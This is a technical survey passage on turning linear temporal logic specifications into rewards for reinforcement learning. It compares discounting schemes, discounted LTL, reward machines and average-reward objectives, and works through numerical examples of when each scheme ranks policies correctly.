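*Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) also keeps a mild discount on the other steps. An accepting state gives a reward of 1 − γ_B and discounts what follows by γ_B. Every other state gives no reward and discounts by γ. Since γ is below 1, every update is a contraction, so standard Q-learning converges to the correct values.

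Both factors must tend to 1, and γ must do so faster, in the sense that

(1 − γ) / (1 − γ_B) → 0

One choice that meets this condition is γ_B = 1 − √(1 − γ), which gives γ_B = 0.99 at γ = 0.9999. Under the condition, the value of every memoryless policy on the product tends to its satisfaction probability. The proof goes as follows:

1. Every return lies between 0 and 1. A run with b accepting visits returns at most 1 − γ_B^b, because discounting the other steps can only lower the return.
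2. Take an accepting state to which the policy keeps returning, with n other steps between visits on average. Its value v is at least (1 − γ_B) + γ_B · γ^n · v. Solving for v and using γ^n ≥ 1 − n(1 − γ) shows that v is at least 1/(1 + n(1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B)), which tends to 1 under the condition.
3. A satisfying run first has to reach such a state. If this takes m steps on average, the delay multiplies the value by at least γ^m, which also tends to 1.
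4. A failing run makes accepting visits only before it settles. If it settles after m′ steps on average, its expected return is at most 1 − γ_B^m′, which tends to 0.

Satisfying runs therefore have value 1 in the limit and failing runs have value 0, so the average over all runs is the satisfaction probability. The number of policies is finite, so above some threshold γ′ the optimal policy maximises the satisfaction probability.

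Step 2 shows why γ has to approach 1 faster than γ_B. If a policy makes one accepting visit after every k other steps, its value at the visit is (1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_B · γ^k). If the two discounts are equal, this value tends to the average reward, 1/(k + 1), as they approach 1, so frequent visits again score higher than rare ones. At γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, the values from Bozkurt and colleagues' experiments, the score is 0.99 for k = 10, 0.91 for k = 100 and 0.50 for k = 1,000. A patrol that is certain to return every 1,001 steps therefore scores lower than a risky policy that reaches the vault at once with probability 0.6 and stays there.

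Step 4 shows why γ_B must also tend to 1. If γ_B stays at 0.9 while γ tends to 1, the ratio still tends to 0, but failing runs keep much of their value.

Hahn and colleagues point out that running ordinary Q-learning, with its own discount γ, on the discounted sum with ζ gives the two-discount scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues with γ_B = ζγ. The factor ζ brings the score close to the satisfaction probability, and γ makes the learning algorithm converge.

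### Eventual discounting

Voloshin and colleagues drop the second factor. Under their "eventual discounting", each accepting state gives a reward of 1 and discounts later rewards by γ, and all other states leave the discount unchanged. Multiplying the return by 1 − γ gives the score of the ζ scheme with ζ = γ. They contribute an error bound that holds for every γ, so no limit is needed.

Let O be the expected number of accepting visits in the runs of a policy that fail. The score is never below the satisfaction probability, and it exceeds it by at most ln(1/γ) · O. From this they derive that the satisfaction probability of the optimal policy under eventual discounting falls short of the best possible one by at most

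2 · ln(1/γ) · (the largest O of any policy)

The factor 2 is unnecessary. A policy's score is never below its satisfaction probability, so the optimal policy's score is at least the best satisfaction probability. It is therefore enough to bound how far the optimal policy's score exceeds its own satisfaction probability. If the largest O is 20 and the designer accepts a loss of 0.01, the bound requires γ above 0.99975 with the factor 2 and above 0.9995 without it.

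However, the designer does not know O, because it depends on the transition probabilities, which determine how likely each policy is to fail after an accepting visit. In a finite environment the largest O is finite, so the error vanishes as γ tends to 1, but the designer still does not know how large γ must be.

### Many visits and then a failure

Suppose one policy makes 20 accepting visits and then always fails, while another satisfies the specification with probability 0.8 and otherwise fails without any accepting visit. The second policy scores 0.8 at every ζ. At ζ = 0.9, the first scores 1 − 0.9^20, or 0.878, so the agent prefers a policy that is certain to violate the specification. At ζ = 0.99, the first scores 0.182, so the agent correctly prefers the second.

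The score of a run that is certain to fail depends on the number of visits before the failure:

| Accepting visits before failure | ζ = 0.9 | ζ = 0.99 | ζ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.878 | 0.182 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.634 | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.632 |

The policy that satisfies the specification with probability 0.8 has the higher score when ζ is above 0.2^(1/n), where n is the number of accepting visits. The threshold is about 0.923 for 20 visits, 0.984 for 100 and 0.998 for 1,000. The threshold for the ramp and the corridor, p^(1/(n−1)), has a similar form, but there n counts steps.

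No value of ζ works for every choice of transition probabilities, even if the states and actions stay the same. Suppose every step a robot takes in a certain room is accepting and has probability c of dropping it into a pit. Its score is (1 − ζ)/(1 − ζ(1 − c)). If c is 0, the robot satisfies the specification with certainty and scores 1. If c is 0.001, it fails with certainty but still scores 0.91 at ζ = 0.99. For any ζ the designer chooses, a small enough positive c makes this room score higher than an alternative that succeeds with probability 0.8. The scheme is therefore not an optimality-preserving translation, although it removes the bias against slow policies.

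The room example also shows that separate discounting is not robust. With c = 0.0001 and ζ = 0.99, the score is 0.99, within 0.01 of the maximum, but the satisfaction probability is 0. A learner that stops at a nearly optimal policy may therefore choose one that never satisfies the specification.

Even where the theory permits any ζ, finite learning can make two choices hard to rank. In a model named "deferred", by Hahn and colleagues, the agent chooses once between two chains of 20 states. The first makes accepting steps throughout and then ends in a non-accepting component. The second has no accepting steps until it ends in an accepting component. The second chain has satisfaction probability 1, so its exact score is higher at every ζ. But at ζ = 0.5, the first chain's 20 accepting steps score about 0.999999, which a learner cannot distinguish from 1.

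Hahn and colleagues ran Q-learning for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps and averaged five experiments at each ζ. At low ζ, the algorithm rated the two chains equally good, so the resulting policy chose between them at random and satisfied the specification with probability 0.5. As ζ rose, this probability jumped to 1. The first chain's estimated score kept falling and reached the chain's true satisfaction probability of about 0 at ζ = 0.9999.

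### No gain for "always" goals

For G dock, the automaton takes an accepting step at every moment until the robot first leaves the dock. So counting accepting steps is the same as counting time, and the new schemes coincide with a uniform discount.

In the chemical plant with the clogged cooling line, flushing scores 0.9 under the ζ scheme. Waiting leads to certain overheating at step 100 and scores 1 − ζ^99. Flushing scores higher only if ζ is above 0.1^(1/99), or about 0.977, the same threshold as with the uniform discount.

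The designer can lower the threshold by changing the automaton. An automaton that takes an accepting step only at every tenth safe moment expresses the same specification, since a run is safe forever exactly when it takes infinitely many accepting steps. Waiting then produces only nine accepting steps, and the threshold falls to 0.1^(1/9), or about 0.774. But this has almost the same effect as raising ζ, and the problem returns if the plant overheats at step 1,000. The automaton matters because the score depends on how many accepting steps a failing run takes, while the satisfaction probability depends only on the specification.

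### Without any discount on time

The ζ scheme with a goal state and eventual discounting both do not discount the time between accepting steps, which corresponds to γ = 1 in the notation of Bozkurt and colleagues. This removes the bias against rare visits but also the contraction that makes values easy to compute.

The Bellman equation sets the value of each state equal to the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. For an inescapable pit with γ = 1, the equation is V(pit) = V(pit), which every number satisfies. If a learner begins with V(pit) = 1, no update lowers this value. The ramp then gets a value of 0.6 · 1 + 0.4 · 1 = 1, the same as the corridor. With γ below 1, the equation becomes V(pit) = γ · V(pit), and only 0 satisfies it.

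In *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward*, Xuan and Wang (2024) examine whether repeated updates still converge to the right values when γ = 1. They start from an earlier result that the solution is unique if all states in non-accepting final components have value 0. Starting every value at 0 keeps these states at 0, because they get no reward and lead only to each other.

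A single update may then fail to reduce the largest error, since most states have no discount. But from every state outside the non-accepting final components, the run has some chance of reaching an accepting state, where the discount γ_B applies. Over enough updates, this discount spreads to all the other states. If ε is the smallest non-zero transition probability and n′ is the number of non-accepting states outside those components, every n′ + 1 updates multiply the largest error by at most

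1 − (1 − γ_B) · ε^n′

So the error shrinks exponentially, but the guaranteed rate can be very slow. With γ_B = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and n′ = 5, every six updates multiplies the error bound by 1 − 10^(−7), so a tenfold reduction is guaranteed only after about 138 million updates. The bound assumes the least likely transitions throughout, so actual convergence can be much faster.

The theorem covers the evaluation of one fixed policy with known transition probabilities, but not Q-learning, which must find the best action from samples. Hahn and colleagues give an example in which Q-learning fails at γ = 1. In the starting state, action *a* makes an accepting step but leads to a dead end half the time, and action *b* leaves the state unchanged. The learner updates the value of *b* towards the highest value in that state, so the value of *b* can never fall. After a few lucky trials of *a* followed by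 several of *b*, the value of *b* can be close to 1, although the true value of the state at ζ = 0.5 is below 0.75. If the learner gets a reward of 1 at every accepting step until it reaches the goal, its estimates grow without limit, even though no policy in this example has any chance of satisfying the specification.

They therefore recommend a γ slightly below 1. A sufficient value always exists, because with bounded total rewards a Blackwell optimal policy also maximises the undiscounted total. But the general bound on this value is too close to 1 to be of much practical use. For an environment with n states whose probabilities are fractions with numerators and denominators up to M, the bound is 1 − 1/((n!)² · 2^(2n+3) · M^(2n²)). With two states and M = 10, this is already within about 2 · 10^(−11) of 1.

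### Rewards that rise with the count

*Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (Shao and Kwiatkowska, 2023) reduces the value of early accepting visits, which a failing policy may also make. It counts accepting visits up to a maximum K. The reward r at an accepting visit may depend on this count but never exceeds a limit U. The discount is 1 − r at accepting visits and γ at all other steps.

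If γ is 1, the rewards r₁, r₂, … of a run add up to

r₁ + (1 − r₁) · r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) · r₃ + … = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)…

With endless visits, the product on the right tends to 0 and the sum is 1, as before. A constant reward of 1 − ζ gives the ζ scheme again. If the rewards instead rise from 0.01 to 0.1 over the first ten visits, a run that fails after ten visits scores 0.43, against 0.65 with a constant reward of 0.1. For a run that fails after 20 visits, the scores are 0.80 and 0.88, so the rising rewards help most when a run fails early.

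Shao and Kwiatkowska also give formulas for the parameters, U = 1/C and γ = 1 − 1/(C · N + D). Here C is the expected number of accepting visits before a run gets stuck in a non-accepting component, N is the expected number of steps between accepting visits once a run has settled in an accepting component, and D is the expected number of non-accepting states a run visits before reaching that accepting component. A designer who knows the number of states |S| and the smallest non-zero transition probability p can replace both C and D with |S|/p, and N with |S|.

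These formulas leave out the gap δ between the best policy and the next best, so they can select the wrong policy. Suppose policy A satisfies the specification with probability 0.5 and makes one accepting visit whenever it fails. Policy B satisfies it with probability 0.501 and makes no accepting visit when it fails. With a constant reward of U and almost no discount on time, A scores 0.5 + 0.5U and B scores 0.501, so B scores higher only if U is below 0.002. With five states and a smallest probability of 0.499, the formula allows U of about 0.1. The condition of Hahn and colleagues includes δ and gives the right answer here. Since f is 0.5 for policy A and δ is 0.001, it requires 1 − ζ to be below 0.002. However, a designer who does not know the transition probabilities will not know δ.

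### The published comparisons

Early experiments showed that the schemes can find satisfying policies, but few tested cases in which the choice of ζ matters. In 2018, Hahn and colleagues applied the ζ scheme to 21 models, including the five-by-five grid of Sadigh and colleagues, and used a model checker with full access to each model to confirm the probabilities that the agent had learned. In 19 of the models, the maximum satisfaction probability was 1, so in theory any ζ would have worked.

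Bozkurt and colleagues tested their scheme on two grids in which the robot moved as intended with probability 0.8 and sideways otherwise. On the first, the robot had to settle in a safe region and never enter certain cells. After 100,000 episodes of up to 100 steps, it had learned to take a longer route that almost surely avoided a violation instead of a short route with a 0.2 probability of one. On the second, it had to check on a baby repeatedly, return to its charger, and alert an adult if the baby woke. The product for this task had 940 states. Neither experiment compared the scheme with another.

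In 2020, Hahn and colleagues compared four schemes on 11 models: the goal state, a reward of 1 at every accepting step until the run reaches the goal, the discounted sum with ζ, and the ordinary per-visit reward. All four used Q-learning with γ = 0.99999. The search over learning parameters took 207,900 runs and more than 100 days of processor time. For each scheme and model, they reported the fastest setting whose estimated value was within 5 per cent of the highest, and checked whether its policy came within 1 per cent of the best satisfaction probability.

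| Scheme | Models where the fastest setting failed the check | Time on the five-by-five grid (seconds) | Time on a grid with random wind (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal state | 6 of 11 | 1.56 | 52.28 |
| Reward of 1 until the goal | 7 of 11 | 7.34 | 56.57 |
| Discounted sum with ζ | 2 of 11 | 0.46 | 4.28 |
| Per-visit reward | 0 of 11 | 20.69 | 67.55 |

The times are for the fastest setting that passed both tests. The goal state and the discounted sum had similar speeds on most of the other models. The second scheme overestimated values by a factor of up to about 3.5. Hahn and colleagues attribute this to a known bias of Q-learning combined with highly variable returns.

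The per-visit reward's lack of failures is misleading. One of the models has a policy that is certain to make an accepting step every second step, and another policy that with probability 0.9 makes one at every step. The second policy earns a higher per-visit reward, but Q-learning returned the first because it had not converged to the policy with the highest reward, so it satisfied the specification by accident. Learning with the per-visit reward was also the slowest on 10 of the 11 models. The best satisfaction probability was again 1 in all but one of the models, so the comparison is better evidence about learning speed than about the errors that ζ leaves.

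In 2023, Shao and Kwiatkowska compared their method with those of Hahn, Bozkurt and a third group, running each method 100 times and using a model checker to compute each policy's exact satisfaction probability. They set U = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. On an eight-by-eight frozen lake, where the agent moves as intended only a third of the time, their fastest versions converged after about 150,000 steps, while the three older methods had barely begun to converge after 1.2 million. Most of this gain came from a technique that uses each real step to update the agent's values for every automaton state, not just the current one, rather than from the new rewards. On a larger office grid, learning converged in 96.8 seconds with the counter alone, 70.2 with this technique alone and 27.5 with both.

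In a separate test, U = 0.5 or γ = 0.9 prevented convergence to the best policy, while U = 0.01 or γ = 0.995 did no harm. This supports choosing a small U and a γ close to 1, but the test covered only one small environment. Even the default values favour frequent visits. With a constant reward of U = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, a guaranteed visit after every ten other steps is worth only 0.54.

### Continuous states

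The threshold theorems rely on there being finitely many policies. With continuous states or actions there can be infinitely many, and Voloshin and colleagues note that the largest O may then be infinite. There may be no limit across policies on the number of accepting visits before failure, in which case the error bound is vacuous at every γ.

In such cases a threshold may not exist. Suppose that a controller can set a valve to any opening c greater than 0, and that each accepting step then causes a permanent failure with probability c. Every opening is certain to cause failure eventually, but the score approaches 1 as c approaches 0. At every γ below 1, some opening therefore scores higher than a different policy that succeeds with probability 0.8. If the valve could close completely, c = 0 would give both the highest score and certain success. This fits a suggestion by Voloshin and colleagues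 that the guarantee may still hold if the set of policies is compact, which roughly means that it contains its limits, and the environment changes continuously. They leave the proof to future work.

Their experiments do not settle the question. All the agents used eventual discounting, and the experiments compared training with and without a replay technique similar to the one Shao and Kwiatkowska used. The five tasks included steering a point through coloured zones and driving a simulated car around a circular track. The technique sped up learning on every task except the car. The agents appeared to do what the formulas required, but nobody could compute the satisfaction probability in the continuous environments.

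## Discounting inside the temporal logic

The reward schemes described so far keep the specification fixed and are meant to approximate its satisfaction probability. Discounted LTL changes the specification instead. Its operators give each run a score between 0 and 1 that depends on how soon events happen, and the agent maximises the expected score. The discount factor is part of the goal, so there is no discount threshold to find, but the designer has to decide whether the new goal is the intended one.

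### From true or false to a score

Under ordinary LTL, a server that answers every request at once and a server that takes a year both satisfy "every request eventually gets a response". To distinguish such systems, Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2014), in *Discounting in LTL*, added a discounted "until" operator to the ordinary ones. Its weights decrease strictly towards 0 as time passes, for example λ^i or 1/(i + 1) at step i. Their purpose was verification, so a system's score is that of its worst run. They proved that an algorithm can decide whether this score reaches a given threshold, and that with exponential weights the problem is in the same complexity class as checking ordinary LTL. *Near-Optimal Scheduling for LTL with Future Discounting* (2014) approximates the scores by constructing, for any tolerance ε, an automaton whose value on each run is at most ε below the run's exact score.

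*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) applies the logic to Markov decision processes with unknown transition probabilities. It uses the expected score over all runs instead of the score of the worst run. It also requires every temporal operator, including "next", to be discounted exponentially with a factor λ below 1.

Let ρ be the sequence of labels along a run, starting at step 0, let ρ_i be the part of ρ from step i onwards, and let v(φ, ρ) be the score of φ on ρ. The rules are

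v(p, ρ) = 1 if the basic fact p holds at step 0, and 0 otherwise

v(¬φ, ρ) = 1 − v(φ, ρ)

v(φ ∨ ψ, ρ) = max( v(φ, ρ), v(ψ, ρ) )

v(X_λ φ, ρ) = λ · v(φ, ρ_1)

v(φ U_λ ψ, ρ) = sup over i ≥ 0 of min( λ^i · v(ψ, ρ_i), min over j < i of λ^j · v(φ, ρ_j) )

"And" takes the minimum of two scores. As in ordinary LTL, F_λ φ stands for true U_λ φ, and G_λ φ stands for ¬F_λ ¬φ, which gives

v(F_λ φ, ρ) = sup over i ≥ 0 of λ^i · v(φ, ρ_i)

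v(G_λ φ, ρ) = 1 − sup over i ≥ 0 of λ^i · (1 − v(φ, ρ_i))

For a basic fact p, F_λ p has score λ^n if p first holds at step n, and 0 if p never holds. G_λ p has score 1 − λ^n if p first fails at step n, and 1 if p never fails. With λ = 1, these rules would be those of ordinary LTL. Because the score is a supremum or infimum over steps, it depends on the run's best or worst moment and does not add up over time as a discounted return does.

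### Scores at λ = 0.9

Suppose one policy is certain to reach a goal at step 10, and another reaches it at step 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise never. Under F_λ goal, they score

Certain arrival at step 10 = 0.9^10 ≈ 0.349

Arrival at step 1 with probability 0.4 = 0.4 · 0.9 = 0.36

The agent therefore takes the gamble, although the slower policy satisfies F goal with certainty. The preference reverses when λ is above 0.4^(1/9), or about 0.903.

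With "infinitely often" goals, a run that fails can score higher than one that succeeds. The table gives the scores of three runs, with λ = 0.9 for every operator.

| Run | F_λ a | G_λ a | G_λ F_λ a | F_λ G_λ a | Undiscounted formulas satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a holds for the first 44 steps and never again | 1 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.990 | F a |
| a holds at every fifth step, first at step 4 | 0.656 | 0 | 0.656 | 0.066 | F a, GF a |
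| a holds at every step from step 10 onwards, but not before | 0.349 | 0 | 0.349 | 0.349 | F a, GF a, FG a |

For G_λ F_λ a, the run that stops visiting a after 44 steps loses only 0.9^44, or about 0.010, because it stops so late. The endless patrol loses 1 − 0.9^4, or 0.344, because its first visit comes four steps after the start. Its later gaps are just as long but have less weight, so they don't affect the score. Even a run with a at each of the first 11 steps and never again would score higher than the patrol.

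A patrol that visits at steps 4, 9 and 14 and then stops forever also scores 0.656. Stopping from step 15 onward gives a loss of 0.9^15, or 0.206, which is less than the loss of 0.344 from the late start. Only the largest loss counts, so the agent has no reason to continue patrolling.

This affects even the two-place building with the sticking door. The robot starts at the dock, so it cannot reach the vault before step 1 and loses at least 0.1. Going to the vault and staying there is optimal for G_λ F_λ vault. Staying only until step 21 and then returning to the dock for good is also optimal, because being away from the vault from step 22 onwards loses less than 0.1. This second policy satisfies GF vault with probability 0. A λ closer to 1 only delays when the robot can leave, to about step 459 at λ = 0.99. With an ordinary per-visit reward, the optimal policy is to stay at the vault at every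 discount factor.

Some satisfying runs also have scores that do not approach 1 as λ does. If the robot's waits between visits double each time, a wait that starts near step i lasts about i steps and lowers the score by about λ^i · (1 − λ^i). However close λ is to 1, one of the waits lowers the score by nearly a quarter, so the run's score stays near 0.75.

### Operators that expire

In 2017, Littman and colleagues proposed a similar logic for reinforcement learning, geometric LTL, in which each operator expires with some probability θ at each step. F_θ p is satisfied if p holds at some step before the operator expires, and G_θ p is satisfied if p holds at every step until it expires. A run's score is the probability, over the random expiry times, that it satisfies the formula.

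For a single basic fact p, this is the same as discounted LTL with λ = 1 − θ. If p first holds at step n, the "eventually" operator is still active with probability (1 − θ)^n. If p first fails at step n, the "always" operator has already expired with probability 1 − (1 − θ)^n. A discount factor of 0.9 therefore means the operator has a 10 per cent chance of expiring at each step.

Littman and colleagues translate a formula into a small decision process with an accepting and a rejecting state, combine it with the environment, and maximise the probability of acceptance. They demonstrated this on grids of 25 cells, where the agent had to reach a red cell without entering a blue one, and then reach a green one. The combined process had 98 states. When blue cells formed a partial wall between red and green, the optimal path went around the wall to reach red and then straight through the wall to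 green, because blue cells were forbidden only until the agent reached red. The designer did not have to balance separate rewards for red and green. The examples show optimal paths but do not test how many samples a learner would need.

Alur and colleagues object that the meaning of nested operators in this logic is unclear. "Always eventually a" illustrates the problem. The 2017 construction accepts a run if the outer "always" expires while the inner "eventually" is still unfulfilled. Suppose both operators expire with probability 0.1 per step and the run never visits the vault, so a never holds. At each step, the inner operator expires with probability 0.1, which leads to rejection. With probability 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.09, the inner operator survives and the outer one expires, which leads to acceptance. The run therefore gets a value of 0.09/0.19, or about 0.47, for visiting the vault infinitely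 often.

*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) gives a later definition that avoids this. The outer "always" succeeds only if the inner formula holds at every step up to and including the one at which the outer operator expires. A run in which *a* never holds therefore scores 0. The patrol that visits every fifth step scores 0.44, compared with 0.656 in discounted LTL, because the inner operator can expire in each gap between visits. The run that stops after 44 steps still scores 0.990, so this definition still ranks it above the patrol.

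### A reward machine for equal discount factors

Alur and colleagues prove that if all operators in a formula have the same λ, a reward machine with discount factor λ can reproduce the score exactly on every run. The impossibility theorem for discounted rewards concerns the probability of satisfying ordinary LTL, so the two results are consistent.

The machines for simple formulas are small. For F_λ p, the machine pays nothing until p holds and then pays 1 − λ at every step forever. If p first holds at step n, the discounted sum is

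(1 − λ) · (λ^n + λ^(n+1) + …) = λ^n

For G_λ p, the machine gives a reward of 1 − λ at every step until p fails and nothing afterwards, for a discounted total of 1 − λ^n. The rewards for "eventually" and "always" applied to basic facts are therefore the uniform discounting schemes for reaching a goal and staying safe, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The same policies are optimal under discounted LTL as under those schemes, including the ramp at a low λ.

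For larger formulas, the construction combines the machines of the parts:

1. For a negation, replace each reward c with (1 − λ) − c. A constant reward of 1 − λ adds up to 1, so the new total is 1 minus the old one.
2. For "next", add one initial step with no reward. This delays all later rewards by a step and so multiplies the total by λ.
3. For "or", run both machines and pay rewards that keep the running total equal to the larger of their two totals. After n steps, neither machine can add more than λ^n to its total. Once the totals differ by at least λ^n, the lower one can never overtake the higher, and the construction drops it.
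4. For "eventually", start a new copy of the inner machine at every step and keep the running total equal to the largest total of any copy. Drop copies that can no longer win, and stop starting new ones when the largest total is at least λ^n.
5. For "until", combine the maximum over starting times with a minimum that checks whether the left-hand formula has held so far.

The main difficulty is showing that the resulting machine has finitely many states, since it must store the difference between two totals, which is a real number. The proof uses the fact that within any loop, each machine adds either 0 at every step or 1 − λ at every step to its total. The difference, divided by λ^n, then either stays at zero or grows until one machine is eliminated after finitely many steps. Only finitely many differences can occur before that.

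The agent can then run any standard algorithm for discounted reward on the product of the environment and the machine. Some optimal policy needs only finite memory, but the amount can grow with λ. Alur and colleagues consider the formula G_λ p ∧ F_λ ¬p in an environment where p holds until the agent chooses to end it. If the agent ends p at step k, the score is the smaller of 1 − λ^k and λ^k. The best k is 7 at λ = 0.9 and 69 at λ = 0.99. The agent has to count to k, so the machine needs at least k states. The undiscounted formula G p ∧ F ¬p is a contradiction, so no run satisfies it, but the best discounted scores at these two values of λ are 0.478 and nearly 0.5.

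### Unequal discount factors

With different factors, an optimal policy may need unbounded memory. Alur and colleagues prove this with three states. The agent first waits for a random number of steps k₀. It then enters a state where p₁ holds, stays for as many steps k₁ as it likes, and finally moves to a state where p₂ holds forever. The formula is F_λ₁ G_λ₂ p₁ ∧ F_λ₂ p₂, with λ₁ < λ₂, and the score is

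min( λ₁^k₀ · (1 − λ₂^k₁), λ₂^(k₀ + k₁) )

A longer stay raises the first term and lowers the second, so the best stay is where they are about equal. This happens when

λ₂^k₁ · (1 + (λ₂/λ₁)^k₀) = 1

With λ₁ = 0.8 and λ₂ = 0.9, the balance is at about 7 steps after a wait of 1 step, 14 after a wait of 10, and 56 after a wait of 50. The agent must therefore remember how long it waited, and no finite memory is enough for every possible wait. If both factors are 0.9, the ratio λ₂/λ₁ is 1 and the balance is at 6.6 steps however long the wait.

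Policies with finite memory can still come arbitrarily close to the best score. In 2023, Alur and colleagues listed as an open problem how to compute optimal policies exactly when the discount factors are unequal, even if the transition probabilities are known.

*Categorizer Automata for Discounted-Sum Payoffs* (2026) studies a related problem, in which policies maximise the expected utility of a discounted sum instead of the expected sum. This could matter to a designer who wants to avoid very low scores, not only raise the average. The paper gives pseudo-polynomial algorithms for a broad class of utility functions and shows that the problem is PSPACE-hard. However, it divides the reward t steps away by d^t, where d is an integer of at least 2. In the notation of discounted LTL, this means λ is at most 0.5, which excludes the milder discounting in the examples here.

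### Scores that change gradually

The main argument for discounted LTL is an advantage it shares with discounted rewards: small errors in the transition probabilities do little harm. If a robot has probability p at each step of leaving a safe room for good, its expected score under G_λ safe is

(1 − λ) / (1 − λ + λp)

| p | Probability of G safe | Expected score at λ = 0.9 | Expected score at λ = 0.999 |
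|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.909 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.991 | 0.500 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.917 | 0.091 |

The satisfaction probability drops from 1 to 0 as soon as p is positive, whereas the discounted score declines gradually. A learner that cannot distinguish p = 0 from p = 0.0001 misjudges the score at λ = 0.9 by less than 0.001. Littman and colleagues make the same argument for expiring operators. For ordinary LTL, Yang and colleagues proved in 2021 that no finite number of samples can guarantee a nearly optimal policy in every environment, unless a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the formula holds.

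Alur and colleagues prove that discounted LTL does allow such a guarantee, even with unequal discount factors. If two runs agree up to step T, their scores differ by at most λ^T, where λ is the largest factor in the formula. At λ = 0.9, looking 44 steps ahead is enough to get within 0.01. The algorithm therefore treats the task as lasting T steps, records the full history of labels, and gives the whole score as a reward at the end.

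The same bound explains why the run that stops after 44 steps scores so high. Up to that point it is identical to a run in which a always holds, which scores 1, so it must score at least about 0.99. The proof of the guarantee relies on runs having similar scores if they differ only after a long horizon, but whether GF a holds depends entirely on what happens after any such horizon.

In practice, the algorithm needs a very large amount of computation, because even a single basic fact gives about 17.6 trillion possible label histories of 44 steps. The reward machine avoids this enumeration if the factors are equal. The 2023 paper by Yang and colleagues generalises the guarantee to every objective whose value depends only slightly on what happens after some finite horizon, and applies it to expiring operators. Its horizon for these operators is longer, because the proof uses the time until all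 of them expire at the same step. For two operators that each expire with probability 0.1 at each step, the horizon is 459 steps at the same accuracy.

### What a score guarantees

For a single "eventually", a high score guarantees a high satisfaction probability. A run scores at most 1 if it reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, so the expected score of F_λ goal is at most the probability of F goal. For example, a policy that scores 0.9 reaches the goal with probability at least 0.9.

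For a single "always", the inequality is reversed, and the expected score is never below the satisfaction probability. This is because a run that never fails scores 1, and a run that fails late scores almost as much. A low score for G_λ safe therefore shows that the robot is unlikely to stay safe forever, but a high score does not show that it will, as the robot with p = 0.001 illustrates.

For "infinitely often", the score gives no general bound in either direction. The run that stops after 44 steps scores 0.990 and violates GF a, while the endless patrol scores 0.656 and satisfies it. A designer who needs GF a must therefore check the learned policy separately, for example by finding the end components where its runs settle.

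### Tasks with a deadline

Discounted LTL fits tasks in which lateness is a form of failure, such as those with a constant chance of breakdown at each step. If a rescue robot's battery has a 10 per cent chance of dying at each step, the gamble that succeeds with probability 0.4 really is the better choice, since it reaches the victim in time in 36 per cent of cases, compared with 34.9 per cent for the slower route. G_λ also suits a mission of random length, such as a delivery flight on which the drone must avoid collisions until it lands.

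Discounting inside the temporal logic does not suit a safety rule for equipment that will run indefinitely, or a patrol that must never end, because late failures hardly affect the score.

For a server that should answer every request promptly, the designer may want to discount the wait for each answer but not the time at which the request arrives. The logic of Almagor and colleagues can express this by combining an ordinary G with a discounted F. Under G F_λ a, the patrol scores 0.656 and the run that stops after 44 steps scores 0, so the patrol correctly ranks higher. But the score depends on the longest wait for a in the entire run. If the vault door can stick, a robot that shuttles forever will almost surely meet jams of every length, so it scores 0 even if it almost always gets through at the first attempt. The undiscounted G also removes the guarantee of learning from finite experience.

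## Average reward for goals that no finite history can violate

Average reward discounts nothing, unlike the schemes so far, which discount steps, accepting steps or temporal operators. An accepting step counts the same at step 10 as at step 10 million, and no finite part of a run affects the score. This suits specifications such as GF vault, whose truth does not depend on any finite part of the run. In *Translating Omega-Regular Specifications to Average Objectives for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Kazemi, Perez and colleagues used this match to build a learning method that never resets the environment, and they extended it in their 2026 article. The method needs restrictions on both the specification and the environment, because average reward by itself measures how often accepting steps occur.

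### The case against discounting in continuing tasks

A policy is commonly defined as optimal under discounting if its return from every state is at least as high as that of any other policy. Such a policy always exists if the agent stores its policy as a table with a separate entry for each state. Large problems have too many states for a table, so the agent uses function approximation, such as a neural network, which can represent only some policies. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, argue that the definition then fails because usually no representable policy is best from every state.

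Suppose a robot's camera cannot distinguish two halls, so the robot must turn the same way in both. Turning left is worth 10 in the first hall and 2 in the second, while turning right is worth 4 and 6. Neither policy is better in both halls, so the designer must decide how much weight to give each hall. Naik and colleagues reject weights based on the starting state, since a long-lived agent may never return to it. A natural alternative is to weight each state by the share of time the agent spends there. If the robot spends 30 per cent of its time in the first hall whichever way it turns, turning left scores 4.4 and turning right scores 5.4.

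With these weights, the discount factor no longer affects the ranking. If the agent's current state follows its long-run distribution, so does every later state, and the expected reward at each step is the average reward r̄. The weighted return is therefore

r̄ · (1 + γ + γ² + …) = r̄ / (1 − γ)

At every γ, the policy with the highest weighted return is the one with the highest average reward.

Ordinary algorithms do not maximise this weighted return. Q-learning chooses the action with the highest discounted value in the current state. In an example by Naik and colleagues, an agent repeatedly chooses between an immediate reward of 1 and a delayed reward of 2. If each choice takes five steps and the reward of 2 arrives on the fifth, the average rewards per step are 0.2 and 0.4. But the agent takes the smaller reward whenever γ^4 is below 0.5, which means whenever γ is below about 0.84.

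A γ close enough to 1 corrects this. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, review a formula that shows why. If a policy has average reward g(s) from state s, then

Discounted return from s = g(s) / (1 − γ) + h(s) + an error that tends to 0 as γ tends to 1

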